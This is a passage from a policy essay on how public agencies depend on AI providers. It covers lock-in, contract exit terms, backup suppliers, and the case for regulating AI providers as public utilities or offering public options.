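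Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder the company disclosed before the auction had been formed one day before Character.AI selected it. That bidder offered $10 million, and the deal set no privacy limits on its use of the data, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

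In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The bid, which also covers the platform, works out to about $1.50 per US account. The company said the service would continue and the buyer would receive user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The objections may have helped win that exception, though the company might have offered it anyway.

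Leaving a supplier protects a person's future conversations, but the supplier may still have the old ones. US bankruptcy law makes it harder for a bankrupt company to sell personal data in ways its privacy policy forbids, but a judge can allow the sale after a hearing. A public agency should be in a stronger position if its contract says that it owns the case records and that the provider must return or delete them. But a patient would depend on the agency to enforce the contract, and might never learn that the provider had gone bankrupt.

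### Where the comparison fails

Pullman was both employer and landlord to its workers, so those who disputed their wages had to consider how it might respond as their landlord. AI providers seldom employ the people who depend on them through public services, and they don't own those people's homes. A claimant who complains about a bad AI summary need not fear that the provider will evict her. A provider could come somewhat closer to Pullman's position if it ran systems for the same person's hospital, school and benefits office, but each of those bodies would still make its own decisions.

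AI providers don't govern their users either. Pullman's residents could vote, but they couldn't vote out the company that owned their homes. A benefits office can overrule its model, and it answers to elected politicians and courts. Voters may not care much about a few thousand wrongly refused claims, but TennCare covers about 1.5 million people, more than a fifth of Tennessee's population, and a governor would find a large enough failure there hard to ignore.

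This protection works only if the public body can change what its supplier does. A judge can order an agency to stop wrongly cutting people off, but the agency may need the supplier's engineers to rewrite the software. If nobody else can do the work by the court's deadline, the supplier can charge more for it.

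## Contracts, exit rights and second suppliers

Many people who write purchasing rules want to prevent that kind of overcharging by keeping it cheap to change providers, which they think makes dependence on an AI provider safe enough. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB) to US federal agencies, follows this approach. Under the memo, agencies should buy from a competitive market and write contracts that keep the cost of changing vendor from becoming prohibitive.

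The economist William Baumol argued in 1982 that even a company with no current competitor has to keep its prices low if a rival could enter the market quickly and leave again without losing money. The argument depends on speed, because if a benefits office needs a year to switch providers, its provider can raise the price now and lower it again when the office starts talking to a rival. A contract term that makes switching cheaper is therefore worth more if it also makes switching faster.

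### Terms a city could get

Data export in open formats costs the supplier little, so a city has a good chance of getting it. The contract also has to cover the links between records, or the city may receive a folder of scanned letters that it can't match to claims. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, suggests a trial export to find the files, permissions and logs that would need separate work. The best time for the trial is before signing, when the supplier still wants the contract.

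A city needs hardly any bargaining power to keep its prompts and test cases, because it can store them itself. OMB tells agencies to test AI systems with data that the vendor can't see, since the vendor could otherwise tune its system to the tests. The software that runs the tests should also be independent of the vendor. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals testing service on 30 November 2026, the same day that Anthropic planned to retire one of its Claude models. A team using Evals to choose a replacement for that model would have had to rebuild its tests at the same time.

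Anthropic gave 61 days' notice of that retirement. A city will usually get the same notice as every other customer, though it can require its integrator to pass the notice on promptly. Two months is enough time to test another model on doctors' letters, but far too little to buy a new system.

A city that signs for several years can often get a cap on price increases. If the invented agency started at $17 million a year with a 5% cap on annual increases, it would pay at most $21.7 million a year after five years, compared with $26 million under an equal split without the cap. But the supplier could retire the capped product or change what it charges for. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OpenAI's federal deal moved from a flat fee to usage-based pricing. A cap on the price per employee wouldn't limit a bill based on tokens. No supplier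 would accept a 5% cap on a $1 introductory price, so an agency that takes such an offer should agree on the second year's price before starting.

Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of the supplier's software and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting it. Small integrators often need a city's business enough to agree to this. The copy should include setup instructions, and an outside engineer should try to build a working system from it at least once.

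### Terms that take a very large buyer

A leading AI provider is much less likely to put a closed model's trained parameters in escrow, because a leak would give away its main asset. Even a national government that obtained an escrow clause would need special hardware to run the model. A US escrow agent would also have to obey an export order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. An open-weight model gives a customer most of the same protection without negotiation.

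Large buyers can pay for a dedicated copy of a model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that this prevents unexpected version changes but can cost more than an API unless the customer uses the copy heavily. Large customers also tend to get longer transition support, such as the NHS's 24 months of help from Palantir. A city might get a few months at hourly rates fixed in advance.

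The US government's newest AI contract clause is good evidence of what even the largest buyer can get. The General Services Administration issued it in September 2026 for federal purchases of language models. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those users accept with a click, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Before replacing a model, a contractor has to make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one while the old one still works, with at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor also has seven days to report a change that makes the model significantly worse, according to Law Zava, but that period starts only when the contractor identifies the change. The agency can also run its own tests on the system its staff use.

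An early draft of the government's AI contract clause included a licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", much like the term that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon. The government dropped the licence from the June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that if an agency ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value. On a $26 million order, the cap is $6.5 million, a small part of the $90 million it would cost to switch.

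The clause offers less protection when an agency buys through an integrator. If another company decides when the model is retired, the integrator only has to pass on the retirement notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and has only a standard click-through agreement with its AI provider. That company can't negotiate the model's retirement date for the department.

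### The law on leaving

| Rule | Applies from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU oversight of suppliers critical to finance | 17 January 2025 | Protects financial firms only |
| EU Data Act: right to switch cloud | 12 September 2025 | Unclear which software it covers |
| White House memo on buying AI | 30 September 2025, for new tenders and renewals | Excludes national security systems |
| UK oversight of suppliers critical to finance | 13 July 2026, for the first four suppliers | Protects financial firms only |
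| US federal clause on language models | 19 October 2026 | Often requires only "reasonable" or "best" efforts |
| EU Data Act: ban on switching fees | 12 January 2027 | Leaves most switching costs in place |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Not yet law | Still a proposal |

The Data Act gives a city in the EU the right to leave its cloud provider, so the city doesn't have to negotiate for it. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains that the Act also binds companies outside the EU that serve customers there. A provider can ask for no more than two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically impossible.

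The coming ban on switching fees would save the invented agency very little, because such fees are a tiny part of its $90 million switching cost. Penalties for leaving early could matter much more. The Act allows proportionate penalties but doesn't define "proportionate". If the agency left two years into a five-year contract at $26 million a year, and a court accepted a penalty of a third of the remaining fees, the agency would owe $26 million. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says it is unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand its data. Whether the Act covers many online software subscriptions is also disputed, so a benefits office can't be sure that its summary tool is covered.

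Enforcement of the Data Act is at an early stage and varies by country. In February 2026, Denmark had a national enforcement law, France expected to debate a bill later in the year, and Cyprus had no draft, according to *Data Act across the EU* (2026). In October, the Dutch regulator was still consulting on 52 pages of guidance with a 28-question contract checklist (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). The European Commission recommended standard cloud contract clauses that month. The clauses are voluntary, but a city with few lawyers could copy them into a tender.

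A proposed amendment could also weaken the rules by exempting some older contracts, including many with smaller software suppliers, from the switching duties until the contracts expire. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position in October, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

Banks have stronger protection than hospitals. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to maintain tested exit plans for suppliers that support their critical work. It also lets European authorities oversee those suppliers directly and fine them up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day they fail to cooperate, for up to six months. The authorities have designated 19 suppliers, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

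The UK designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies as critical third parties in July 2026, nine months after the Amazon outage that affected HMRC. It did not designate OpenAI or Anthropic. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says that the regulators will oversee only the resilience of services to financial firms, and that those firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans. A hospital that uses Amazon's cloud may benefit if Amazon makes its systems more reliable, but the regulators have no duty to consider the hospital's needs.

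OMB's memo requires US agencies to include protections against lock-in, such as portable data and models, rights to code produced under the contract, and clear prices. It excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, though the newer federal clause covers AI-enabled office tools. The memo also suggests favouring vendors that don't tie products together or require a minimum spend. Five months after the memo, Microsoft announced free Copilot for agencies on its top licence, which comes close to the kind of tying the memo discourages.

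The European Commission's 2026 technology sovereignty package addresses the shortage of European suppliers that customers could move to. When the Commission first planned the Cloud and AI Development Act in 2025, it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and set a common policy for public purchases of cloud services. Euronews' *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (2026) reported a mixed response in June. More capacity would make exit rights more useful, but it will take years to build.

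### What a second supplier must not share

A service that can't change suppliers quickly can keep a second one ready. In a hypothetical example, an office has two AI suppliers, each available 99.5% of the time, so each is down for 43.8 of the year's 8,760 hours. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that both suppliers use the same cloud, and its failures cause 8 of each supplier's 43.8 hours of downtime. Both are down for those 8 hours, and their other 35.8 hours of downtime overlap by chance for about 9 minutes. The office therefore has no AI for about 8 hours and 9 minutes a year, 37 times as long as before.

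The office also loses time whenever it switches. If the first supplier breaks down 30 times a year, and staff take ten minutes each time to notice and move to the second, the office loses five hours a year. Other customers switching from the first supplier may also overload the second. If this happened during a tenth of the first supplier's downtime, the office would lose more than four additional hours a year.

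A second supplier should use a different cloud, and its traffic should reach the office through a different network company. It should also use a different underlying model, because two products that both contain Claude could fail together. The login system matters too, since caseworkers who can't sign in can't use either supplier. Even competing brands can still fail at the same time, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did in September 2026. Lu and colleagues also recommend diversifying chips, technical experts and energy suppliers, though an office has little control over which chips its suppliers use.

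For a service outside the United States, the supplier's home government may be the hardest thing to diversify. The House of Lords Library reports that a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court lost her Google and Amazon accounts after US sanctions. It adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced restrictions similar to those on Fable 5. A foreign hospital with contracts for both Claude and ChatGPT has some protection against a fault at one company, but very little against a US government order. An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines, or a publicly run model in its own country, would be a better backup against such an order, even if it were less capable.

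Developing an independent alternative can take years. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June 2026 that it would replace Palantir with ChapsVision, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. It had signed its first contract with Palantir ten years earlier.

### What it costs to keep a second supplier ready

The hypothetical benefits agency could spend $47 million in advance on security approval, prompts and connections for a rival's system. Switching later would then cost $43 million instead of $90 million, and the yearly price under an equal split would fall from $26 million to $21.3 million. Over five years the agency would save $23.5 million, half of what it spent. Under an equal split, an agency recovers half of any switching cost it pays early, because the most it would pay its provider falls by the full amount but the price falls by only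 half as much.

Suppose the agency also spends $4 million a year on running the second system, which includes sending it some real claims, retesting both models after updates, and renewing its approval. The backup would then cost $43.5 million over five years after the savings on price, or $8.7 million a year. If the two suppliers shared a cloud as in the earlier example, the agency would avoid about 36 hours of downtime a year, minus the time lost in switching. It would also have another supplier in place if its main provider withdrew.

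That could be a good deal for a hospital where a short outage puts patients at risk, but it is harder to justify for a benefits agency that can wait a day. The $8.7 million would pay for about a quarter of the caseworkers the agency would need to do everything without AI, and keeping some of them would protect it even if every provider failed. Such an agency would probably do better to keep its prompts and test cases in common formats, which makes any later switch cheaper, than to pay for a complete second system.

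The second model will also behave differently, so two claimants with similar letters could get different summaries depending on which supplier's model was in use that day. Caseworkers who rarely see the backup won't know its usual mistakes. The agency can reduce this problem by regularly sending the backup a share of the claims. If the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, a 5% share would be about 100 a week.

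The differences can also be useful. In the earlier test of 5,000 letters, the old model got 150 wrong and the new one 140, but both were wrong on only 40. If the agency ran both models on every letter and caseworkers checked the 210 where only one model was right, it could reduce the errors from 150 to 40. In practice, caseworkers would have to check more than 210, because two correct summaries can look different.

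Many customers never test their exit plans. An agency that handles claims may discover during an outage that only the main supplier knows a password, or that the second supplier has no spare capacity. It could find such problems earlier by cutting one team off from the main supplier for a week, with little warning, and recording how many claims the team finishes and how many it gets wrong. A city could run this test without a special contract term.

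Managers could understandably want to avoid the drill, because it would make some claimants wait longer. If a team of 20 that normally handles 240 claims a day loses a fifth of its output for five days, 240 claims will be late. But in the hypothetical office that lost its AI without a backup, 1,320 claims piled up in the same time.

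## Regulating AI providers as public utilities

A small city that can't negotiate with an AI provider or pay for a backup could still get decent terms if the law required the provider to offer them to everyone. Households get electricity this way. They don't have to negotiate the price or notice before disconnection, because public utility regulation covers both. This regulation determines whom privately owned essential services must serve, at what price and how reliably.

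### From grain elevators to electricity

In the 1870s much of the Midwest's grain passed through tall Chicago warehouses called elevators. Nine firms controlled fourteen of them and agreed on their prices each year. Illinois set a maximum price, and two elevator owners, Ira Munn and George Scott, argued that the state was in effect taking their property. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the state. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that people who use their property in ways in which the public has an interest must let the public control it for the common good. Justice Stephen Field warned in dissent that legislatures could then set the price of almost anything. He was largely right, since in 1934 the court let New York fix the price of milk. Later rulings give owners some protection by requiring regulated prices to leave them a reasonable return.

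Utility law has covered businesses as varied as blacksmiths, wharves, slaughterhouses and insurers (Sitaraman, 2026, *AI as a Public Utility*). Other activities typically depended on these businesses, and competition between them typically worked badly, but no checklist determined which ones qualified as utilities.

### What the rules require

A duty to serve obliges a company to supply every lawful customer on reasonable and equal terms. An AI provider with this duty couldn't drop a benefits office because the government had fined the company. Without the requirement of equal terms, it could still quote the office a prohibitive price. US railroads, for example, had to publish their prices and charge everyone the same for the same service. Where equal pricing isn't enough, a regulator can set a maximum price.

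Separation rules keep a utility out of certain businesses. A railroad that owned a coal mine could carry its own coal first and leave a competitor's at the pit, so the Hepburn Act of 1906 banned US railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves.

Reliability standards set a minimum level of service, and regulators can penalize companies that miss it. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made standards for the grid mandatory, with fines of up to $1 million a day. After Amazon's outage in October 2025, its cloud customers were entitled only to a credit on their bills.

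Limits on disconnection protect utility customers who can't pay or are in a dispute with the company. In England and Wales, a water company can't cut off a home, hospital or school over an unpaid bill and has to pursue the debt in other ways. US gas pipeline companies need a federal regulator's permission to abandon a service. Under similar rules, an AI provider could sue a hospital over an unpaid bill but couldn't cut off its access to the model.

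### When the supplier goes bankrupt

If a small British energy company fails, the regulator, Ofgem, appoints another as "supplier of last resort", and its customers switch without losing power. Ofgem did this for 28 suppliers with 2.4 million customers between July 2021 and mid-2022, after wholesale gas prices rose far above what a price cap let suppliers charge. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, put the cost at £2.7 billion, or £94 per household.

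Bulb Energy was too big for a competitor to take over immediately, because it had about 1.6 million customers and competitors were losing money on each new customer they took. In November 2021 a court put Bulb into special administration, a form of insolvency in which the administrator's first duty is to keep the service running, and the government lent the money to buy energy. Bulb's customers had power throughout, and Octopus Energy took them over in December 2022. Official forecasters had feared a cost of £6.5 billion, but wholesale prices fell, and in March 2023 the National Audit Office reported public funding of about £3 billion, of which the government expected to recover all but £246 million. Octopus has since repaid its part.

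Appointing a replacement provider would work less well for AI than for electricity. Electricity is the same whoever sells it, but a benefits office that moved to another model would have to retest its instructions on thousands of letters. Special administration fits AI better because the same model would keep running. The administrator could stop training new models, which is very expensive, and only serve existing customers.

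Paying for the computing would still be difficult. Anthropic alone has about $70 billion in commitments due within a year, and an administrator would have to persuade a court or the suppliers to reduce them. Outside the provider's home country, the local subsidiary might own neither the model nor the machines.

### Which layer needs which tool

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) makes a detailed case for applying public utility rules to AI. It divides the industry into four layers. Their earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also proposes licences.

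| Layer | Problem | Proposed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Few makers and scarce supply | Subsidies that help new makers; equal access while chips are scarce |
| Cloud | Three large companies that also compete with their customers | Separation from models and applications; equal treatment at published prices; easier switching |
| Data and models | High costs of entry; providers can favour their own applications | Equal access; shared training; a common API; licences for risky models |
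| Applications | Many firms, which depend on the layers below | Registration with the model or cloud; approval for risky uses |

Cloud companies get the strictest treatment because they sell computing to AI developers and also compete with them. Microsoft, for example, has a stake in OpenAI and could give it scarce computing before serving OpenAI's competitors. Separating the cloud business from AI development would remove that incentive, and cloud companies would sell computing much as power companies sell electricity.

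Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to equal treatment because it is easier to enforce. A regulator can see whether a cloud company owns a model business without auditing thousands of prices and waiting lists. But a separated company could still overcharge customers or turn them away, so they would also require equal treatment where one company is dominant.

For models, they suggest a common API that would let an application send the same request to any provider. The precedent is the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change phone companies. If a common API cut the hypothetical benefits agency's $90 million switching cost by $10 million, the yearly price under an equal split would fall by $1 million. Another idea is federated learning, in which several companies improve one shared model while each keeps its data on its own machines. This would stop the company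 with the most users from using its extra data to pull further ahead.

They argue that regulators needn't wait for AI to mature, because the industry's structure is already stable. Two years later, that looks right for the cloud, where the three largest companies' combined share has hardly changed. It is less convincing for models, since Google lost more than half its share of business spending in a year. They also thought open models might quickly fall behind closed ones, but the average lag was only about four months in early 2026. Their other doubt about open models, that most customers would still run them on one of the same three clouds, has held up better.

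### Bills that follow or reject the approach

The idea has unexpected supporters. Sitaraman quotes Sam Altman's prediction of a future where "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", though a company can charge by usage without wanting to be regulated. On the left, Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* compared AI models to electric infrastructure in July 2025.

On 1 October 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act that borrows from bank licensing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and every company would have to renew its charter each decade. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but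 not both. Jayapal confirmed that Amazon's cloud division would have to sell one of them, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026). The government could also break up companies that used their dominance to lock in users.

Under Jayapal's plan, federal inspectors could order a company to shut down its systems. That might protect Americans from a dangerous model, but it would also give Washington a second way to cut off a foreign hospital's supplier. The plan is not yet a bill and doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a small integrator would need a charter.

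Other proposals focus more on permission to release a model than on the terms of supply. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would require federal approval before a company deployed an advanced system and ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), a campaign plan, cites utility commissions' power to veto major decisions as a precedent for public control. The plan would legally require leading AI companies to balance profit against the public interest. Democrats retake Congress in January 2027, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto any of these proposals.

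R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mainly attacks public ownership, but part of it also applies to utility regulation. It argues that officials would end up deciding which companies deserve support and which technical solutions they develop. The think tank prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

### Setting a price per token

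A regulator that controls prices has to make some of those technical decisions. It usually begins with the company's costs:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + allowed return × capital

Operating cost includes wages and electricity. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years the regulator expects it to last. Capital is the money the company has invested but not yet recovered, and the allowed return on it pays lenders and shareholders.

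An invented AI company has $10 billion of capital, all in equipment, and processes 1,000 trillion tokens a year. The regulator allows a 9% return. In the first year, the price depends on how long the regulator thinks the equipment will last:

| | Five-year life | Two-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Depreciation | $2.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Return on capital | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
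| Allowed revenue | $5.9 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $5.90 | $8.90 |

Both prices are far above the average of about $0.70 that businesses pay for closed models, so only the comparison between them matters. The shorter life makes tokens 51% more expensive. Raising the return from 9% to 12%, which a power company might spend months arguing for, would add just 30 cents to the price.

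Power cables last for decades, so misjudging their lifespan by a year or two hardly affects an electricity bill. AI chips age much faster. If the regulator assumes that $10 billion worth of chips will last five years and they are obsolete after two, the company has recovered only $4 billion. It will ask customers to pay the other $6 billion on top of the cost of new chips. If the regulator refuses, investors will probably demand a higher return before they pay for the next data centre.

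Underestimating how long the chips will last is costly too. If the regulator assumes two years and they last five, customers pay off the equipment in two years, and the price should then drop to $3. A benefits office that left at the end of the second year would have paid for machines that other customers went on using. The company would also be tempted to replace good chips early, because it earns no return on equipment that customers have finished paying for.

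The companies disagree about how long servers stay useful. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own from five years to five and a half. A regulator would know less than either company about how soon better chips would arrive.

It would also have to predict demand. If the invented company processed twice as many tokens at the same cost, the five-year price would halve to $2.95. US regulators often take most of a year to set a price, and by then both the equipment and the demand could have changed.

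### Over-investment and capture

Setting prices from costs can also encourage a company to spend too much. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that if a utility's allowed return is higher than what it pays to raise money, it profits from extra investment even when customers don't need it. Suppose the invented AI company can raise money at 7% and is allowed to earn 9%. In the first year, another $1 billion of equipment would bring its shareholders $20 million beyond the cost of the money and add $290 million to customers' bills, assuming a five-year life and no extra running costs.

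The evidence for this effect is mixed. In studies of US power stations in the 1970s, Léon Courville found over-investment and William Boyes did not. More recently, Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis found that US utilities' approved returns had fallen much less than the cost of capital since the 1980s, and that utilities with a larger gap between the two invested more. In *Are Data Centers to Blame for Rising Electricity Prices?*, Farrell (2026) blames the US system of electricity monopolies for rising bills.

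AI companies are already investing enormous sums without a guaranteed return. If demand falls short, their shareholders and lenders lose money. If regulators set prices to cover the companies' costs, hospitals and benefits offices could end up paying for unused data centres instead.

Regulated companies may also gain influence over the regulator, which economists call capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it mainly serves them. A single ruling can be worth millions to a company, so it hires lawyers and experts, while each customer has too little at stake to do the same. Stigler noted that the US airline regulator had not allowed a new major airline since 1938. He and Claire Friedland had earlier found that regulation made no clear difference to electricity prices.

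Regulatory capture can be crude. In 2021 the Ohio power company FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to a company controlled by the man who was about to become the state's chief utility regulator. But capture isn't inevitable. Congress ended most control of airline fares and routes in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines, and fares fell.

An AI regulator would be an obvious target for industry influence, because many of the people who understand the technology work for the companies it would oversee. These companies already have reasons to lobby the regulators of other industries. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* predicts that they will try to shape electricity prices and utilities' investment plans, because power is becoming one of their main costs.

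AI providers are also helping to write the rules on AI. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress "remarkably self-serving". Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Lobbying for weak rules is not yet regulatory capture, but companies that do it are likely to continue once a regulator exists.

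Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that unless regulators act first, the largest AI companies may absorb their competitors in a crash like those of the railroad era.

### Whether an AI model is a natural monopoly

Regulators usually accept these problems because they think competition would be worse. *When Monopoly Comes Naturally* (Borenstein, 2026) gives the example of a city with two water companies, each with its own pipes under every street. One company could supply everyone at a much lower cost. Water supply is a natural monopoly, which means the average cost keeps falling as one company serves more of the market.

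Narechania and Sitaraman see the same features in machine learning, because a model is expensive to train and each additional user can supply data that improves it. Grogan argues that training is not a lasting barrier because it is a large but occasional expense, whereas running the model costs money with every request. OpenAI also used less computing in the first, most expensive stage of training GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, and later training made GPT-5 the better model.

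In a hypothetical market, each company spends $5 billion to train a leading model, and running models for all customers costs a total of $50 billion, regardless of the number of companies. One company could serve the whole market for $55 billion, while five would spend $75 billion. On cost alone, this market is a natural monopoly. But the extra $20 billion pays for four more attempts at a good model and gives customers alternatives if the first supplier fails or raises its prices, whereas a second set of water pipes would only deliver the same water. With several strong competitors and falling prices, the case for treating models as a natural monopoly is weak. Local electricity networks fit the definition far better, and cloud computing is somewhere in between.

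Utility law doesn't require a natural monopoly, however. *Munn* involved nine elevator firms. Sitaraman also includes "functional monopolies", where high switching costs leave a customer with only one practical supplier. The hypothetical benefits agency is in that position, even though many companies initially competed for its business.

Requiring equal treatment may help such an agency more than price control. If its provider had to charge existing customers the same as new ones, the agency would pay about $17 million a year instead of $26 million, and no regulator would have to guess how long a chip lasts. The provider could respond by raising its price for new customers, but it would lose sales. It could also make its products too different to compare, which a regulator could watch for.

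### Lawful customers and dangerous uses

A duty to serve would stop a provider from cutting off a hospital to get its way. It could also stop the provider from refusing a lawful use that it considers dangerous.

Amazon faced this choice in January 2021, days after a mob attacked the US Capitol. It removed the social network Parler from its cloud service with about a day's notice, after sending the company 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. A judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. Some people thought Amazon had acted responsibly by refusing to help organise more violence, while others objected that a private company had silenced a legal business that millions of people used.

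People who favour a duty to serve say that elected legislatures should decide which uses are too dangerous, because a provider's executives answer to shareholders instead of voters. If the three or four leading providers all ban the same use, customers have no alternative, and the ban has much the same effect as a law. Even a principled refusal can become a threat, because a provider that is free to drop a hospital over one research project can influence what else the hospital does.

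The Pentagon made a similar argument in its dispute with Anthropic, when it insisted on being able to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. But the Pentagon was a poor example of a customer that needed protection, because it had another supplier within hours.

On the other side, some uses may be lawful only because legislators haven't thought of them yet. AI providers often learn what a model can do months before anyone outside the company does. They are also more involved in what their customers do than older utilities were. A phone company only carries a conversation between two criminals, whereas a model asked to plan a cyberattack writes the plan.

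The government may also be the dangerous customer, and it helps write the law. If AI replaces police officers and soldiers who could have refused an order, a provider's right to refuse may be the only check left. Relying on a few companies for that check is uncomfortable, but it may be better than having none.

Older utilities could refuse some requests for service. A railroad, for example, had to carry passengers but could refuse someone carrying dynamite. Under a similar rule, an AI provider would have to supply every lawful hospital and benefits office, but could ban particular uses if it published the ban in advance and applied it to every customer. It could then refuse to help anyone design a pathogen, but couldn't threaten to cut off one hospital over an unrelated dispute. Because a provider might still write a general rule to target a single customer, a regulator or court would need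 the power to strike down bans unrelated to safety.

US gambling law offers another model. When the police notify a phone company in writing that a customer is using a line for illegal betting, the company must cut it off after giving the customer reasonable notice, and the customer can challenge the cutoff in court. This takes the decision away from the company. It works badly when the law doesn't yet cover a new danger, and it doesn't help when the police themselves are misusing the service.

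Sitaraman and Narechania suggest borrowing a rule from banking that would require cloud companies to know who their customers are. They add that governments could license users, or make providers liable for what customers do, which would push providers to screen them. They accept that such checks might keep smaller companies out of the market. Liability also conflicts with a duty to serve, because a provider worried about liability will refuse anyone who looks risky. The EU's rules on basic bank accounts handle this conflict fairly well. Banks must offer an account to anyone legally resident in the EU, but must refuse if opening it would break money laundering law. They normally have to give their reasons for a refusal in writing.

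The length of notice matters as much as the reason for refusal. If a hospital laboratory asks for help with a dangerous experiment, the provider should be able to block that request at once, but it has no good reason to stop summarising doctors' letters for the wards on the same day. A sensible rule would allow the immediate refusal but require a year or more of notice, and perhaps a regulator's approval, before the provider withdrew the rest of the service.

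These compromises would work best if the duty covered only civilian essential services. A benefits office usually has little bargaining power and few dangerous uses for a model, while an army has a lot of both. Some customers don't fit either description. A police force might use one model to direct ambulances and officers to emergencies and to search recordings of a protest. The provider could refuse the second job and keep doing the first, but only if the force had set them up as separate systems.

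## Public options for essential AI services

A duty to serve works only where a court or regulator can enforce it, and a foreign AI provider may still have to stop service if its home government orders it to. A government can reduce that risk by supplying part of the service itself. A public option is a service that government supplies or guarantees at a controlled price, alongside private ones that people remain free to choose. The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott set out the idea in *The Public Option* (2019). Max Read's *What if the Post Office had its own A.I. model?* cites public universities and the US Postal Service, which competes with UPS and FedEx, as examples.

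### How a public option lowers prices for people who don't use it

Suppose a government AI service offers to do the invented benefits agency's work for $15 million a year, when the cheapest private rival charges $22 million. Moving would still cost $90 million, but the most the agency would pay its present provider would fall from $40 million to $33 million a year, and the price under an equal split would fall from $26 million to $22.5 million. If forty similar agencies bargained in the same way, they would save a total of $140 million a year without moving. Lock-in would still cost each agency $9 million a year.

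Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, call this a "competitive baseline" that private companies must match to win business. (Nathan Sanders is not the senator.) They prefer it to the senator's plan for the government to take half the stock of the leading AI companies, because a government that owns shares gains when those companies do well and so has a reason to go easy on them. It would also lose some money on its shares whenever its hospitals bargained hard with them.

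A public option gives an agency leverage only if the provider believes the agency could leave. If the public service has room for only two of the forty agencies, most of them can't credibly threaten to leave. The public service also has to offer more than a model, because an agency needs someone to host the model, connect it to the payment system and provide support when it breaks.

American cities have tested public options for internet access. In 2010 the city-owned power company in Chattanooga, Tennessee, began selling very fast fibre connections to every home and business in its area, helped by a federal grant of about $111 million for its electricity grid. *Community-Owned Fiber Networks* (2018), a Harvard study, compared 27 public networks with their private competitors. In 23 of the 27 places, the public network had the cheapest basic broadband, with prices 2.9% to 50% lower.

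Those figures show what the public networks' own customers saved, but there is less evidence on everyone else. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for public networks, reported that Time Warner Cable held its prices steady in Wilson, North Carolina, after the city built a network, while raising them in nearby towns. That is what the theory predicts, but the evidence covers only one town and comes from an advocacy group. In 2011 North Carolina passed a law that made it very hard for other cities to do what Wilson had done.

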